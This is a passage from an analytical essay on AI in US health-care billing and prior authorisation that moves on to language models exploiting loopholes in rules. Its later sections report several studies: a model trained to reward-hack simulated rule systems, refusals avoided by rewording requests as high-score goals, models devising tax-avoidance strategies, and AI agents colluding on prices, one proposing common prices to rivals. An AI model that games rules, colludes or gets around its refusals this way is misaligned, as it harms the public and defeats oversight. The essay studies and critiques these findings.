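In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the case depends on who or what made them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how it developed nH Predict, what savings it expected, how it rewarded staff and whether it designed the program to replace doctors' decisions.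 The order exempts the program's data, rules and source code. A trial could therefore establish who made the decisions without establishing how accurate the predictions were.

The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the program's effect from that of any other policy changes made at the same time.

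No court has yet ruled on the merits. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana faces a similar suit over the same tool. Cigna faces one over a different system, which its doctors allegedly used to deny claims in batches at about one a second.

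### What reversals on appeal can show

The claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the plaintiffs' complaint, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct.

The same difficulty arises across Medicare Advantage as a whole, where insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, or about 6%. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the refusals appealed. PHTI, citing KFF, gives a recent reversal rate of 82%.

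People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the 88% of refusals that were not appealed may have been right more often. Some refusals are also reversed because of a document the insurer had not seen, so they were reasonable on the evidence available at the time. But about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged in 2023. If even a quarter of them were wrong, that would be 700,000 wrong refusals, more than twice as many as were overturned on appeal.

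HEALTH CARE un-covered cites federal investigators who found that about 95% of appealed denials for nursing facilities ended in approval, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. Such high rates suggest that insurers issue many denials they can't defend. But the small gap between the two figures gives little reason to think that naviHealth's denials were much worse than other companies'.

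### How Medicare pays its WISeR contractors

Traditional Medicare used prior authorisation for very few services until January 2026, when CMS started a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, including spinal steroid injections and skin substitutes for wounds. A technology company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. Doctors may treat the patient without asking first, but the same company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

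The contractor earns money only when it refuses. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the payment for a refused request is:

payment = 0.25 × B × (1 − d) × Q

B is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area has the service, less the patient's share. The discount *d* is the proportion of claims for the service that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. Q depends on the contractor's quality score and can be 1, 0.95 or 0.9. For a hypothetical service with B of $2,000 and a discount of 10%, the contractor earns nothing for an approval, but a refusal brings it $450 with a good quality score and $405 with the worst.

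The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out several safeguards that CMS has added. A clinician must review every refusal, and CMS audits decisions. The contractor gets one payment per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and pays for the review of each resubmission itself. It loses the payment if the doctor wins an appeal.

These rules make a refusal risky for the contractor when the doctor is likely to fight it. They do little for a patient who gives up, because CMS then pays for the refusal whether or not the care was justified. Under the guide, the contractor also loses the payment if it approves a resubmission sent within 120 days, but a later attempt counts as a new request. The contractor therefore appears to keep the payment for its first refusal even if it later approves the same treatment.

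The quality score does little to deter hasty refusals. With the figures above, a contractor with a good score and 100 lasting refusals earns $45,000. If hasty reviews dropped its score to the worst level but produced 112 lasting refusals, it would earn $45,360. CMS's power to withhold payments or expel a contractor from the pilot is a stronger deterrent.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country and found that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other listed services by 19.5% in the first six months, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that prior authorisation caused the fall.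 Neprash said that they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, and the contractors' payments don't depend on which it was.

Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to records that CMS released to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for them. One contractor, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that in Texas, officials estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt. Insurers in general approve about nine in ten. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so an honest reviewer might also have a higher refusal rate. Independent doctors would have to review a sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, to tell whether the refusals were justified.

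Much of the early trouble came from delay. Contractors were supposed to decide within three days, but *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that in February one had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Within three months CMS had written to four of the six contractors about such failures. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (Parker Poe, 2026) reports that CMS made Virtix submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines. A rushed launch explains the backlogs better than the payment formula does, since an undecided request earns the contractor nothing. One contractor told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

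The pilot's future is uncertain. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee has approved a bill that would cut off its funding, and the stopgap law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026. Even if the pilot continues, the savings may be modest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the listed services, and that rising prices caused most of the growth in that spending. In January 2026 CMS changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide, and it expects spending on them to fall by nearly 90% without the need for denials.

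### A prisoner's dilemma

Hospitals add codes and insurers refuse or reduce claims, which gives each side a reason to buy better software. The contest resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by making a certain choice whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when both make it than if neither had.

The payoffs below are illustrative and are in millions of dollars a year, compared with a year in which neither side automates. Software costs its owner $2 million. A side that automates alone wins $10 million from the other. If both automate, these gains cancel, and each side spends a further $1 million on extra disputes.

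| | Insurer does not automate | Insurer automates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital does not automate | Hospital 0, insurer 0 | Hospital −10, insurer +8 |
| Hospital automates | Hospital +8, insurer −10 | Hospital −3, insurer −3 |

If the insurer has no software, the hospital gains $8 million by automating. If the insurer has software, automating cuts the hospital's loss from $10 million to $3 million. The insurer faces the same choice, so both automate and together lose $6 million.

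Real hospitals and insurers deal with each other year after year, so they can agree on limits, such as shared criteria for a disputed diagnosis. But a hospital has contracts with many insurers, and an agreement with one does not bind the others. An insurer can also recover some losses through higher premiums, so it may fight less hard than the table implies.

Some evidence suggests that the contest has begun. Several people at the PHTI workshop described "bot wars", in which the two sides' software exchanges repeated messages about a single request. One provider complained that bots keep asking questions and that the review queue keeps growing. These were anonymous remarks from people in the industry, and nobody counted the messages. PHTI also reports that insurers and vendors say AI speeds up individual steps, but it finds no evidence yet that AI lowers the average cost per claim once the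 price of the software is included.

### Who bears the cost

A hospital or practice that automates early can earn more for a while. Dai and colleagues expect insurers to respond by cutting the basic rates they pay when contracts come up for renewal, and these cuts can also affect practices that never gained from automating.

Suppose an insurer pays ten practices $100,000 each. Eight buy scribes and bill 10% more, so the total rises from $1 million to $1.08 million. The insurer then cuts all its rates by 7.4% to bring the total back to $1 million. The eight now receive about $101,900 each, a gain of less than 2% before they pay for the software. The other two receive about $92,600. If they also buy scribes, and the insurer adjusts its rates again, all ten return to $100,000 and each has a subscription to pay for, though the last to adopt never had the temporary gain.

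Small practices and clinics that serve poor patients are likely to be among the last to adopt AI scribes, because they have less money and fewer staff to set up the software. PHTI cites federal data suggesting that non-adopters are disproportionately small, rural and independent. This is plausible, but the data come from a survey of hospitals' use of predictive AI, so they are only indirect evidence of who uses scribes. An insurer could spare late adopters by cutting rates only where coding had suddenly increased, though this would also penalise a practice whose coding increased because it had corrected its records.

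Both hospitals' and insurers' software can harm patients. When software raises the billing level of a visit, a patient who owes a percentage of the bill pays more, and employers and workers later pay higher premiums. When the insurer's software refuses care, the patient waits, goes without or pays. The families named in the UnitedHealth suit paid around $220,000 between them. Under WISeR, an Oklahoma rancher with back pain spent ten hours on the road to get one injection, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). He learned during his first trip that he needed approval and had to come back about a month later. Sixteen hospitals in Washington surveyed by their own association reported waits of four to eight weeks for approval alone, for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

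### When automation could lower costs

The case for automation starts with how badly the manual process works. People still handle most prior authorisation by phone or fax. PHTI cites estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40–50 and the provider $20–30. Many rounds concern a missing document or a mistyped name.

Software could settle these cases while the patient is still in the room. In PHTI's example of the 18 physiotherapy sessions, the system would tell the doctor that the insurer can approve 12 immediately and what information it needs for the rest. Optum Rx reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information in a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic. The company measured its own results, but they are plausible for requests that failed because of paperwork. Some Medicare Advantage insurers have reported almost instant approvals where the criteria are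 very clear, according to CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025).

This would add an administrative saving to the payoff table for each side that automates. If the saving were $5 million, both sides would be $2 million better off when both automated, and there would be no dilemma.

Whether that happens depends partly on the number of rounds. At the midpoint of PHTI's estimates, a round costs the two sides $70. If software halves that cost but doubles the number of rounds, they save nothing. The number of rounds will fall only if the doctor's software can retrieve the insurer's requirements in advance. A federal rule moves toward this by obliging Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer to offer an electronic connection for requirements and decisions by January 2027.

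Getting insurers to agree on the criteria themselves is harder. Four large insurers between them require prior authorisation for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those. The federal rule standardises how insurers send their criteria but lets each define medical necessity as it likes. Faster exchange therefore helps most with straightforward requests, while the most expensive disputes are about whether a particular patient needs the treatment.

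Even a fast, cheap system that saved on administration could raise total spending if doctors' software learned to phrase every request to meet the published criteria. The insurer would then have a reason to tighten its criteria or add checks, and exchanges between doctors and insurers would multiply again. Automation is most likely to save money where the criteria rest on facts that neither side can easily reword, such as a scan result or a record of earlier treatment, and where reviewers are paid the same whether they approve or refuse a request.

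## Language models that find loopholes in rules

Billing software mostly exploits gaps that people already know about. A hospital's managers know that acidosis can raise the price of a bowel operation, and the software finds the patients who have it. Language models might also find gaps that nobody has noticed, in any rules they are given.

### Schneier's prediction

In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (2021), the American computer-security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that AI would find loopholes in tax codes, financial regulations and other rules faster than governments could close them. He treats a tax code as a kind of program that takes in a year's financial information and produces the amount of tax owed. Like programs, laws contain mistakes, some of which can be exploited. His longer essay *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) describes an oversight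 in the 2017 US tax law that left some bereaved military families with unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. Congress took two years to correct it, even though it was not a loophole that anyone could use to lower their tax.

Tax lawyers have always looked for loopholes, but Schneier argues that AI could find many more, and faster. Schneier doubts that the US tax authority could cope with dozens of new loopholes at once, let alone thousands. To find them, an AI system would need rules in a form it can process, a goal, and feedback on how well it is doing. Chess provides all of these, but most human institutions don't, and in 2021 Schneier thought their ambiguity would protect them for a while. In the long run, defenders would gain more because they could search a law for loopholes before it took effect, but older rules would be exposed in the meantime.

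Language models have since weakened that protection, because they can read ambiguous rules directly. In May 2026, Schneier argued in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that models good at finding flaws in software should be equally good at finding tax loopholes. Mozilla had used an Anthropic model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Schneier was also confident that the big investment banks were already secretly searching tax codes, but offered no evidence. The comparison is weakest on feedback, because an attacker can immediately test whether an attack on a program works, while a tax adviser may wait years for an audit or a court ruling.

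People's instructions to AI agents have loopholes too. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) imagine an insurer's AI agent that is asked to clear a backlog of claims and does so by denying them all. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions differ from what the person instructing it meant.

### How SocioHack works

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026) tests part of Schneier's prediction with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real rules with loopholes that regulators, legislators or courts later closed, removed the fixes, and checked whether a model would rediscover the loopholes. These rules cover subjects as varied as share dealing by company insiders, bankruptcy and airline tickets. Another 20 systems are synthetic, with loopholes that the researchers planted. The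 last 20 are versions of the synthetic systems set in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, to remove any resemblance to real institutions.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, writes the plans. It reads the rules, its role and a table of points. In the airline system, for example, a traveller earns one point for each dollar saved and 50 for arriving safely. The model's task is to plan for a high score, and its instructions don't mention loopholes.

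A second model, Google's Gemini-3-flash, simulates society. It matches the plan to a fixed list of possible actions, works out their consequences from a set of written assumptions, and adds up the points. Qwen has no access to the list or the assumptions.

The points are not yet the reward. In each round Qwen writes six plans, and each plan's reward is:

R = e + q

The first term, *e*, is 1 if the plan is valid and beats the best score so far, and 0.5 if it is valid but doesn't beat that score. The second term, *q*, runs from 0 to 1 according to the plan's rank among the valid plans in that round. A plan that breaks a rule added in an earlier round gets no reward. The table shows a hypothetical round in which the best score so far is 100 and the ranks are evenly spaced.

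| Plan | Points | e | q | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breaks an added rule | 0 | – | 0 | −0.92 |
| B | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.42 |
| C | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| D | 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.08 |
| E | 90 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | +0.33 |
| F | 120 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | +1.08 |

Training then makes Qwen more likely to write plans like F and less likely to write plans like A. For each successful exploit, Gemini also writes a patch, a new rule in ordinary language that forbids it. Qwen reads all the patches so far before writing the next six plans. The main experiment ran for ten rounds, or 60 plans, in each rule system.

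This is reward hacking with a set of social rules in place of the usual scoring program. The researchers call it "societal hacking".

### What the model rediscovered

The researchers compared training with three ways of searching that left the model unchanged. The simplest drew all 60 plans in one batch. Another showed the model its accumulated patches and asked it again. The third, evolutionary search, repeatedly combined and altered the best plans. They measured recall, the share of known patches whose loophole at least one plan exploited, and precision, the share of successful plans that matched a known patch.

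| Method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, synthetic rules | Recall, fictional rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch, no training | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting, no training | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, no training | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Training | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real rules, training did best on both measures. Four other open models trained the same way rediscovered 46% to 52% of the historical patches, less than the untrained Qwen found in a single batch. The choice of model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the training.

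One case in SocioHack concerns drug patents. Under the US Hatch–Waxman Act, a brand-name drug company can delay approval of a generic competitor for 30 months by suing its maker. Companies obtained several of these delays in a row until Congress limited them to one in 2003. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that competition law could apply when a brand-name company pays a competitor to delay its generic. The earliest patch in SocioHack stopped the repeated delays, and the next ones restricted the payments. Later patches limited repeated lawsuits and the practice of extending protection through minor changes to a drug, which Congress has considered restricting but has not.

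Both models' training data probably included these reforms and proposals, so the matching order may not show that a model can forecast future law. Gemini wrote the patches, so their order may reflect its training data on patent law as well as the loopholes Qwen found. The most obvious abuse is also likely to come up first both in Congress and in a model's output. The researchers describe the matching order as a tendency, not a guarantee.

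### A penalty twenty times as large

The researchers also varied the points a plan loses for bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, from zero to 20 times the original penalty. With larger penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but its total recall hardly changed.

We can't conclude from this that large fines fail to deter. The reward depends on a plan's rank and on whether it beats the previous best, so a larger penalty matters only if it changes the order of the plans. If all the valid plans in a round lose heavily, the least bad one still earns the highest reward. A real company facing such losses could decide not to try any of the plans.

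Changes to the training method also had little effect. The most effective change, making the model's plans less varied, reduced the share of patches it found on three rule systems from 70% to 57%.

### How much did training add?

The percentages for the real rules are consistent with ten patches per system, the number in the airline case. If every system had ten, training found 196 of the 320 patches and the single untrained batch found 172, a difference of less than one patch per system.

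The difference of 7.5 percentage points is small but probably not due to chance. The researchers ran the insider-dealing rules under 14 variants of the training method, and recall ranged from 30% to 60% with no clear pattern. If recall varied this much from run to run for every rule system, a difference between two averages over 32 systems would typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points.

What the model learned is less clear. Untrained sampling already found over half the patches, so Qwen may have remembered many of them. The researchers chose loopholes that news reports, forums and policy documents had described, and language models are trained on a great deal of such material. The invented rules provide a check because their loopholes never appeared in the news, and training had no lead on them. Evolutionary search did slightly better than training on the synthetic rules, and a single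 untrained batch beat training by more than eight points on the fictional ones.

Another experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers trained Qwen only on the real rules and then tested it on the invented ones. The best version beat direct training on the invented rules by more than 15 points, and it also beat every other method in the table. Memory of famous loopholes can't explain that, so the model probably learned something general about finding gaps. The size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers saved several versions during training, and the 15-point figure comes from the best one.

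The reward may explain part of the trained model's lead on the real rules. A plan that violates a patch gets no reward, so training teaches the model not to repeat itself. Recall counts how many different patches the plans cover, so a model that avoids repetition will score higher even if it gets no better at spotting gaps. The model that read the same patches without training did worst, which suggests that the rule against repetition has little effect unless the model also learns from the reward.

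Broad plans also score well. One airline plan combined so many money-saving tactics that it alone matched nine of the ten later amendments. Averaged over the real rules, the trained model's first successful plan covered 44% of the patches, compared with 34% for the single untrained batch. Most of the trained model's lead was therefore present at its first success, when it had received the least training. Learning does not easily explain this early lead unless the first success usually came after several rounds.

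Finally, language models did nearly all the scoring. Gemini simulated the consequences, wrote the patches and judged which plans matched the historical ones. The researchers checked the matching against human judgements on 100 pairs of plans and patches, and Gemini agreed on 93. In three of the seven disagreements, Gemini had counted a plan as an exploit when the plan merely did what the patch required. Human reviewers also accepted about 90% of Gemini's judgements about which actions a plan involved. These are good results for the steps they cover, but they don't show that the plans would work, because whether a simulated airline notices a trick depends on the assumptions written into the simulation.

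The researchers also tested whether Qwen had learned to write plans that Gemini would score highly instead of finding gaps in the rules. When shown pairs of plans and asked which would score higher, Qwen was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is weak evidence against that possibility, because training could shape a model's plans to suit a scorer without teaching it to predict the scores.

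The same caution applies to "novel" loopholes. The researchers call a plan novel if it is distinct and matches no known patch. About 13% of the trained model's plans for the real rules were novel in this sense, as were about a third of its plans for the invented rules. Some may be real discoveries, but a plan can also match no patch because it would not work, and only a lawyer who knew the rules could tell the difference.

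### Why patches to the wording failed

In five of the real rule systems, training continued for 100 rounds. In the drug-patent system, the model found 64 distinct loopholes and Gemini added 58 patches. Scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing. Many later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones, described in language that sounded more compliant.

The patches often failed because they banned the specific form an exploit took without removing the incentive behind it. For example, if Parliament had ruled that bricked-up windows still counted towards the British window tax, owners could have covered windows with boards instead, or built new houses with fewer of them. A further rule against boards would still have allowed the second option. Owners would have kept looking for ways to have fewer windows as long as windows determined the tax. Only a tax on something else,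 such as the value of the house, would have removed that incentive.

When a model is trained against patches, its reward falls to zero if a plan breaks the text of a patch, but it is not penalised for defeating the patch's purpose. Training therefore favours plans that keep the same mechanism but change the wording, so that they comply with the patch and still score well.

The researchers conclude that the contest between loopholes and patches never settles, but their own figures are more mixed. In the last of the 100 rounds, none of the plans passed the checks in four of the five rule systems, and only 17% did in the fifth. The patches were blocking almost everything the model tried in that round. That doesn't make the patches good rules, since a regulator could stop every loophole by forbidding nearly everything. Nobody measured whether 58 extra restrictions on drug patents would also have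 blocked legitimate conduct.

### Refusal and self-criticism

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. When researchers explicitly told a model to hack a rule system and find a loophole, it often refused. When they asked for a high-scoring plan, it almost never refused, although the resulting plans exploited loopholes too. It also refused far more often with the synthetic rules than with the fictional versions, which had the same planted loopholes in a fantasy setting. Refusal thus depended mainly on how the request sounded. A company could avoid refusal by describing its goal as higher revenue, perhaps without meaning to evade any rules.

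Asking the model to check its own work helped only a little. On average, it flagged 37% of the loopholes it had found. It was fairly reliable when a plan raised an obvious legal or ethical problem, but tended to miss ambiguous procedures and unexpected interactions between rules. The 37% is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because if the model flagged honest plans just as often, its warnings would not help identify loopholes.

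### Asking models for tax strategies

SocioHack counts a plan as a success if it targets the right loophole. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses a stricter test, in which a tax expert judged whether the strategy would work. The three researchers had already proposed in 2022 that tax authorities use AI to search for loopholes. For this paper, they reconstructed 36 known US tax strategies, mostly from a public list of schemes that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, considers abusive. The list leaves out the details, so each strategy took an expert at least nine hours to construct and verify.

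To test whether language models could invent tax strategies, researchers gave two models the relevant laws, a taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, but none of the steps. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 strategies out of 36 that earned the top mark, meaning they worked legally and made commercial sense. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced seven. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist.

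One of o1-preview's tax strategies appears to be new. It combined known legal devices in an unusual way, and a thorough search of court decisions and IRS documents found no earlier description of it. The model's training data might have included a private tax plan that used the strategy, but advisers guard such plans closely.

Memory seems to have played a smaller part here than in SocioHack. If the models had memorised the published schemes, they could have recited them for full marks, yet they failed on more than two-thirds. The stricter standard probably explains much of the gap between this result and the 54% that untrained Qwen achieved on the real rules, since naming the weak point in a law is easier than writing out steps that pass an expert's review.

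Models were much worse at recognising bad strategies. Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered one step in each known strategy so that it would certainly fail, then asked models whether the strategy was still viable, roughly the standard that protects a taxpayer from penalties. Three leading models from 2025 each wrongly judged between 12 and 20 of the 36 altered strategies to be viable. When the models graded complete strategies, their marks correlated only weakly to moderately with the expert's (0.30 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement).

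Searching for loopholes therefore still requires experts, but it may not require many. If checking a strategy takes five hours at $1,000 an hour, checking all 36 of o1-preview's attempts would cost $180,000, or about $16,000 for each one that works. A wealthy client could recover that from a single tax return. The two models' 72 attempts produced one apparently new strategy, so a new loophole would cost around $360,000 on the same assumptions. One success is too few for a reliable estimate, and the models started from laws that the researchers already knew to contain a loophole, an advantage that someone searching the whole tax code would not have.

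Blair-Stanek and colleagues want tax authorities to benefit first. They shared all 36 strategies with IRS researchers and published only five.

### Searching the rules exactly

A language model can misread a law and propose something illegal. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) reduces this risk by translating selected laws into formal rules that a conventional program can search. The program starts with an American technology company that owns a patent. The company can create subsidiaries in other countries and license the patent to them or transfer its ownership. The formal rules determine which steps are legal and what tax is due. A plan's value is the group's profit after tax, minus the cost of setting up the subsidiaries.

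To spot loopholes, the researchers ranked the complete plans by profit. Every plan earns the same revenue from customers in the same four countries, so all of them should leave roughly the same profit, but the ranking showed several sharp steps. The researchers then looked for laws that appeared unusually often in the most profitable plans. Two Dutch provisions appeared about three times per plan in the top group, but less than once per plan in each of the other groups. Another program extracted the structure that the profitable plans shared. It matched the main features of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used for about 20 years to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

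The researchers already knew about this scheme and chose the laws that made it possible, so the result shows that the search works but not that it would find new schemes. The main obstacle is turning a user's sentences into formal rules. The researchers used language models only for this step, and found even the larger ones too unreliable. If newer models can do it well, the approach would meet Schneier's conditions for tax law: exact rules, a clear goal and immediate feedback.

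### Loopholes that nobody asked for

Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked for tax strategies, so the person who typed the request could be held responsible for it. A model that finds a loophole while pursuing some other goal is harder to deal with, because the request may look innocent to everyone involved. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) studied a simple version of this in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*. They gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous instruction and tested whether the models would exploit the ambiguity to pursue that goal.

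Pricing is a more realistic case. Competition law generally forbids companies to agree on prices, but if each independently learns that price cuts start a price war, prices can stay high without any agreement. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models run competing shops in a simulation. Each model set a price, received its own sales and profit figures, and then set its price again. The researchers instructed the models to maximise profit over a long or a short period and did not suggest coordinating.

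Two models with a long horizon settled on prices 22% above the competitive level, and their written reasoning focused on avoiding a price war. With a short horizon, prices stayed competitive. The markup fell to 10% when only one of the two models had a long horizon, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices. It was 36% with three sellers but 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

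*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a more blatant example from a business simulation run by Andon Labs. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents on its own initiative and later noted that the coordination had worked. In a real market, an explicit proposal like this could break the law rather than exploit a loophole in it, but an agent that seeks profit has no built-in reason to stay within the law.

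The main studies differ in what they asked for and in whether the model learned from the results.

| Study | Instruction | Learned from a reward? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | Devise a tax strategy | No | 11 of 36 strategies worked, for the better model |
| Keppo and colleagues | Maximise long-run profit | No | Prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers |
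| *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, one batch | Plan for a high score | No | 53.75% of historical patches |
| *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, training | Plan for a high score | Yes | 61.25% of historical patches |

Giving the models a goal in their instructions produced most of the behaviour, and training them on a reward added a modest amount. A regulation that applied only to how developers train their models would therefore not cover a company that tells an ordinary model to maximise revenue.

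Training could matter more where real feedback is plentiful, and medical billing meets all of Schneier's conditions. The coding rules are written down, the goal is revenue, and the hospital learns whether its wording worked each time an insurer pays or refuses a claim. A vendor that trained a model on these decisions would recreate SocioHack's loop with real money. Each new reason for refusal would act as a patch, and the model would learn to write notes that avoided it. None of these researchers trained a model on real claims, and outsiders can't tell from a finished note whether a vendor has done so, so a regulator would have to ask vendors what they reward their software for.

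## How exploitation across institutions could add up

Governments can recover from overpaying for health care. If Medicare pays private plans too much this year, Congress can change the formula next year. Losses on the same scale in ten other sectors would cost far more, but people could still fix each problem separately. The losses would amount to a catastrophe only if they also destroyed people's ability to fix them, permanently and in many institutions at once.

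### Christiano's scenario

The American AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano described how this could happen in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. The first half of the essay doesn't need an AI system that wants power. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some goals are easy to measure soon after acting. A political campaign can try a hundred messages and see which ones persuade people like Bob to vote for Alice. It can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help to create the society Bob wants.
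2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can try far more strategies than people can.
3. Institutions therefore give AI systems measurable proxies to pursue and let them make more of the decisions. A company's proxy is profit, and a police force's might be the number of complaints and how safe people say they feel.
4. The proxies drift away from what people want. The company ends up making its profit by manipulating customers, and the police reduce complaints by suppressing them.
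5. For a while, people notice and respond with better proxies and new restrictions. As the systems become more complex, people can no longer do this work themselves. They hand it to AI, which again pursues something measurable.
6. Large reforms then meet resistance from the many systems that do well under the existing rules, and people lose the ability to steer their society.

People may get richer for much of this time, and Christiano expects no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals economically and militarily. Clarke (2020) points out in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* that the story does not include human extinction, so it describes a permanent catastrophe only if people cannot get out of it.

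Medical billing provides some evidence for the first four steps, since the illness recorded in billing codes has grown faster than the care provided, and software makes codes easier to search for. But nobody has observed a whole society losing the ability to correct its measures, so the last two steps are conjecture.

### The precedent of linear programming

People have had powerful optimisation tools before. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient method for finding the best solution when the goal and constraints are linear. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* recounts how Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and promised to eat whatever the computer chose. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went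 back to an ordinary diet.

The critic argues that people usually try a new tool on everything, quickly notice where it gives answers they don't want, and stop using it there. Computers have optimised measurable things for decades, yet people still care about love and justice.

Dantzig's problem was unusually easy to notice and correct, though. Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is absurd, while an unnecessary diagnosis of anaemia looks just like a necessary one. The computer only made a recommendation, whereas an AI agent that sets prices or refuses claims can act before anyone reviews its decision. Most importantly, Dantzig would have had to drink the vinegar himself, but a hospital that adds a doubtful diagnosis gains from it and the insurer pays. The history of linear programming is therefore good evidence that people abandon tools that visibly fail them, but weak evidence that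 they would abandon tools that benefit their owners at someone else's expense.

The same critic observed at the end of the 2010s that companies already used a lot of machine learning, yet nothing like Christiano's scenario had appeared. That objection is weaker now but keeps some force, because much of the exploitation in American health care began before modern AI, and there is still little direct evidence of how much AI has added.

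### When effort stops being a signal

People can correct a bad measure only if they can tell good work from bad, and they often judge by signs of effort. Suppose a skilled programmer can write a well-tailored job application in five minutes, while an unskilled one needs half an hour to work out what the job involves. If the better chance of getting the job is worth 15 minutes of work, only the skilled programmer will write one. The application then helps employers identify the skilled programmer, even if they don't care about writing. Economists call such an application a costly signal. Once AI can write the same application in seconds, both programmers will send it.

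In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 programming jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024, from nearly two years before ChatGPT's release to more than a year and a half after it. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long workers spent on it.

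Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, when the average price was about $149. Higher-scoring proposals tended to take longer to write, and the scores predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored proposal, and the scores stopped predicting completion. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to take less time. Employers also had more applications to read, with the average job attracting 63 instead of 29.

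Galdin and Silbert then used data from before ChatGPT to model the market and simulated one in which proposals conveyed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers could compare little except prices. Wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%. Employers lost little because the less able workers they hired also charged less.

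The changes in who got hired are simulated, not observed on the website. The simulation also gives employers no new way to judge ability. They still see workers' reputations and other visible characteristics, but in the model these explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

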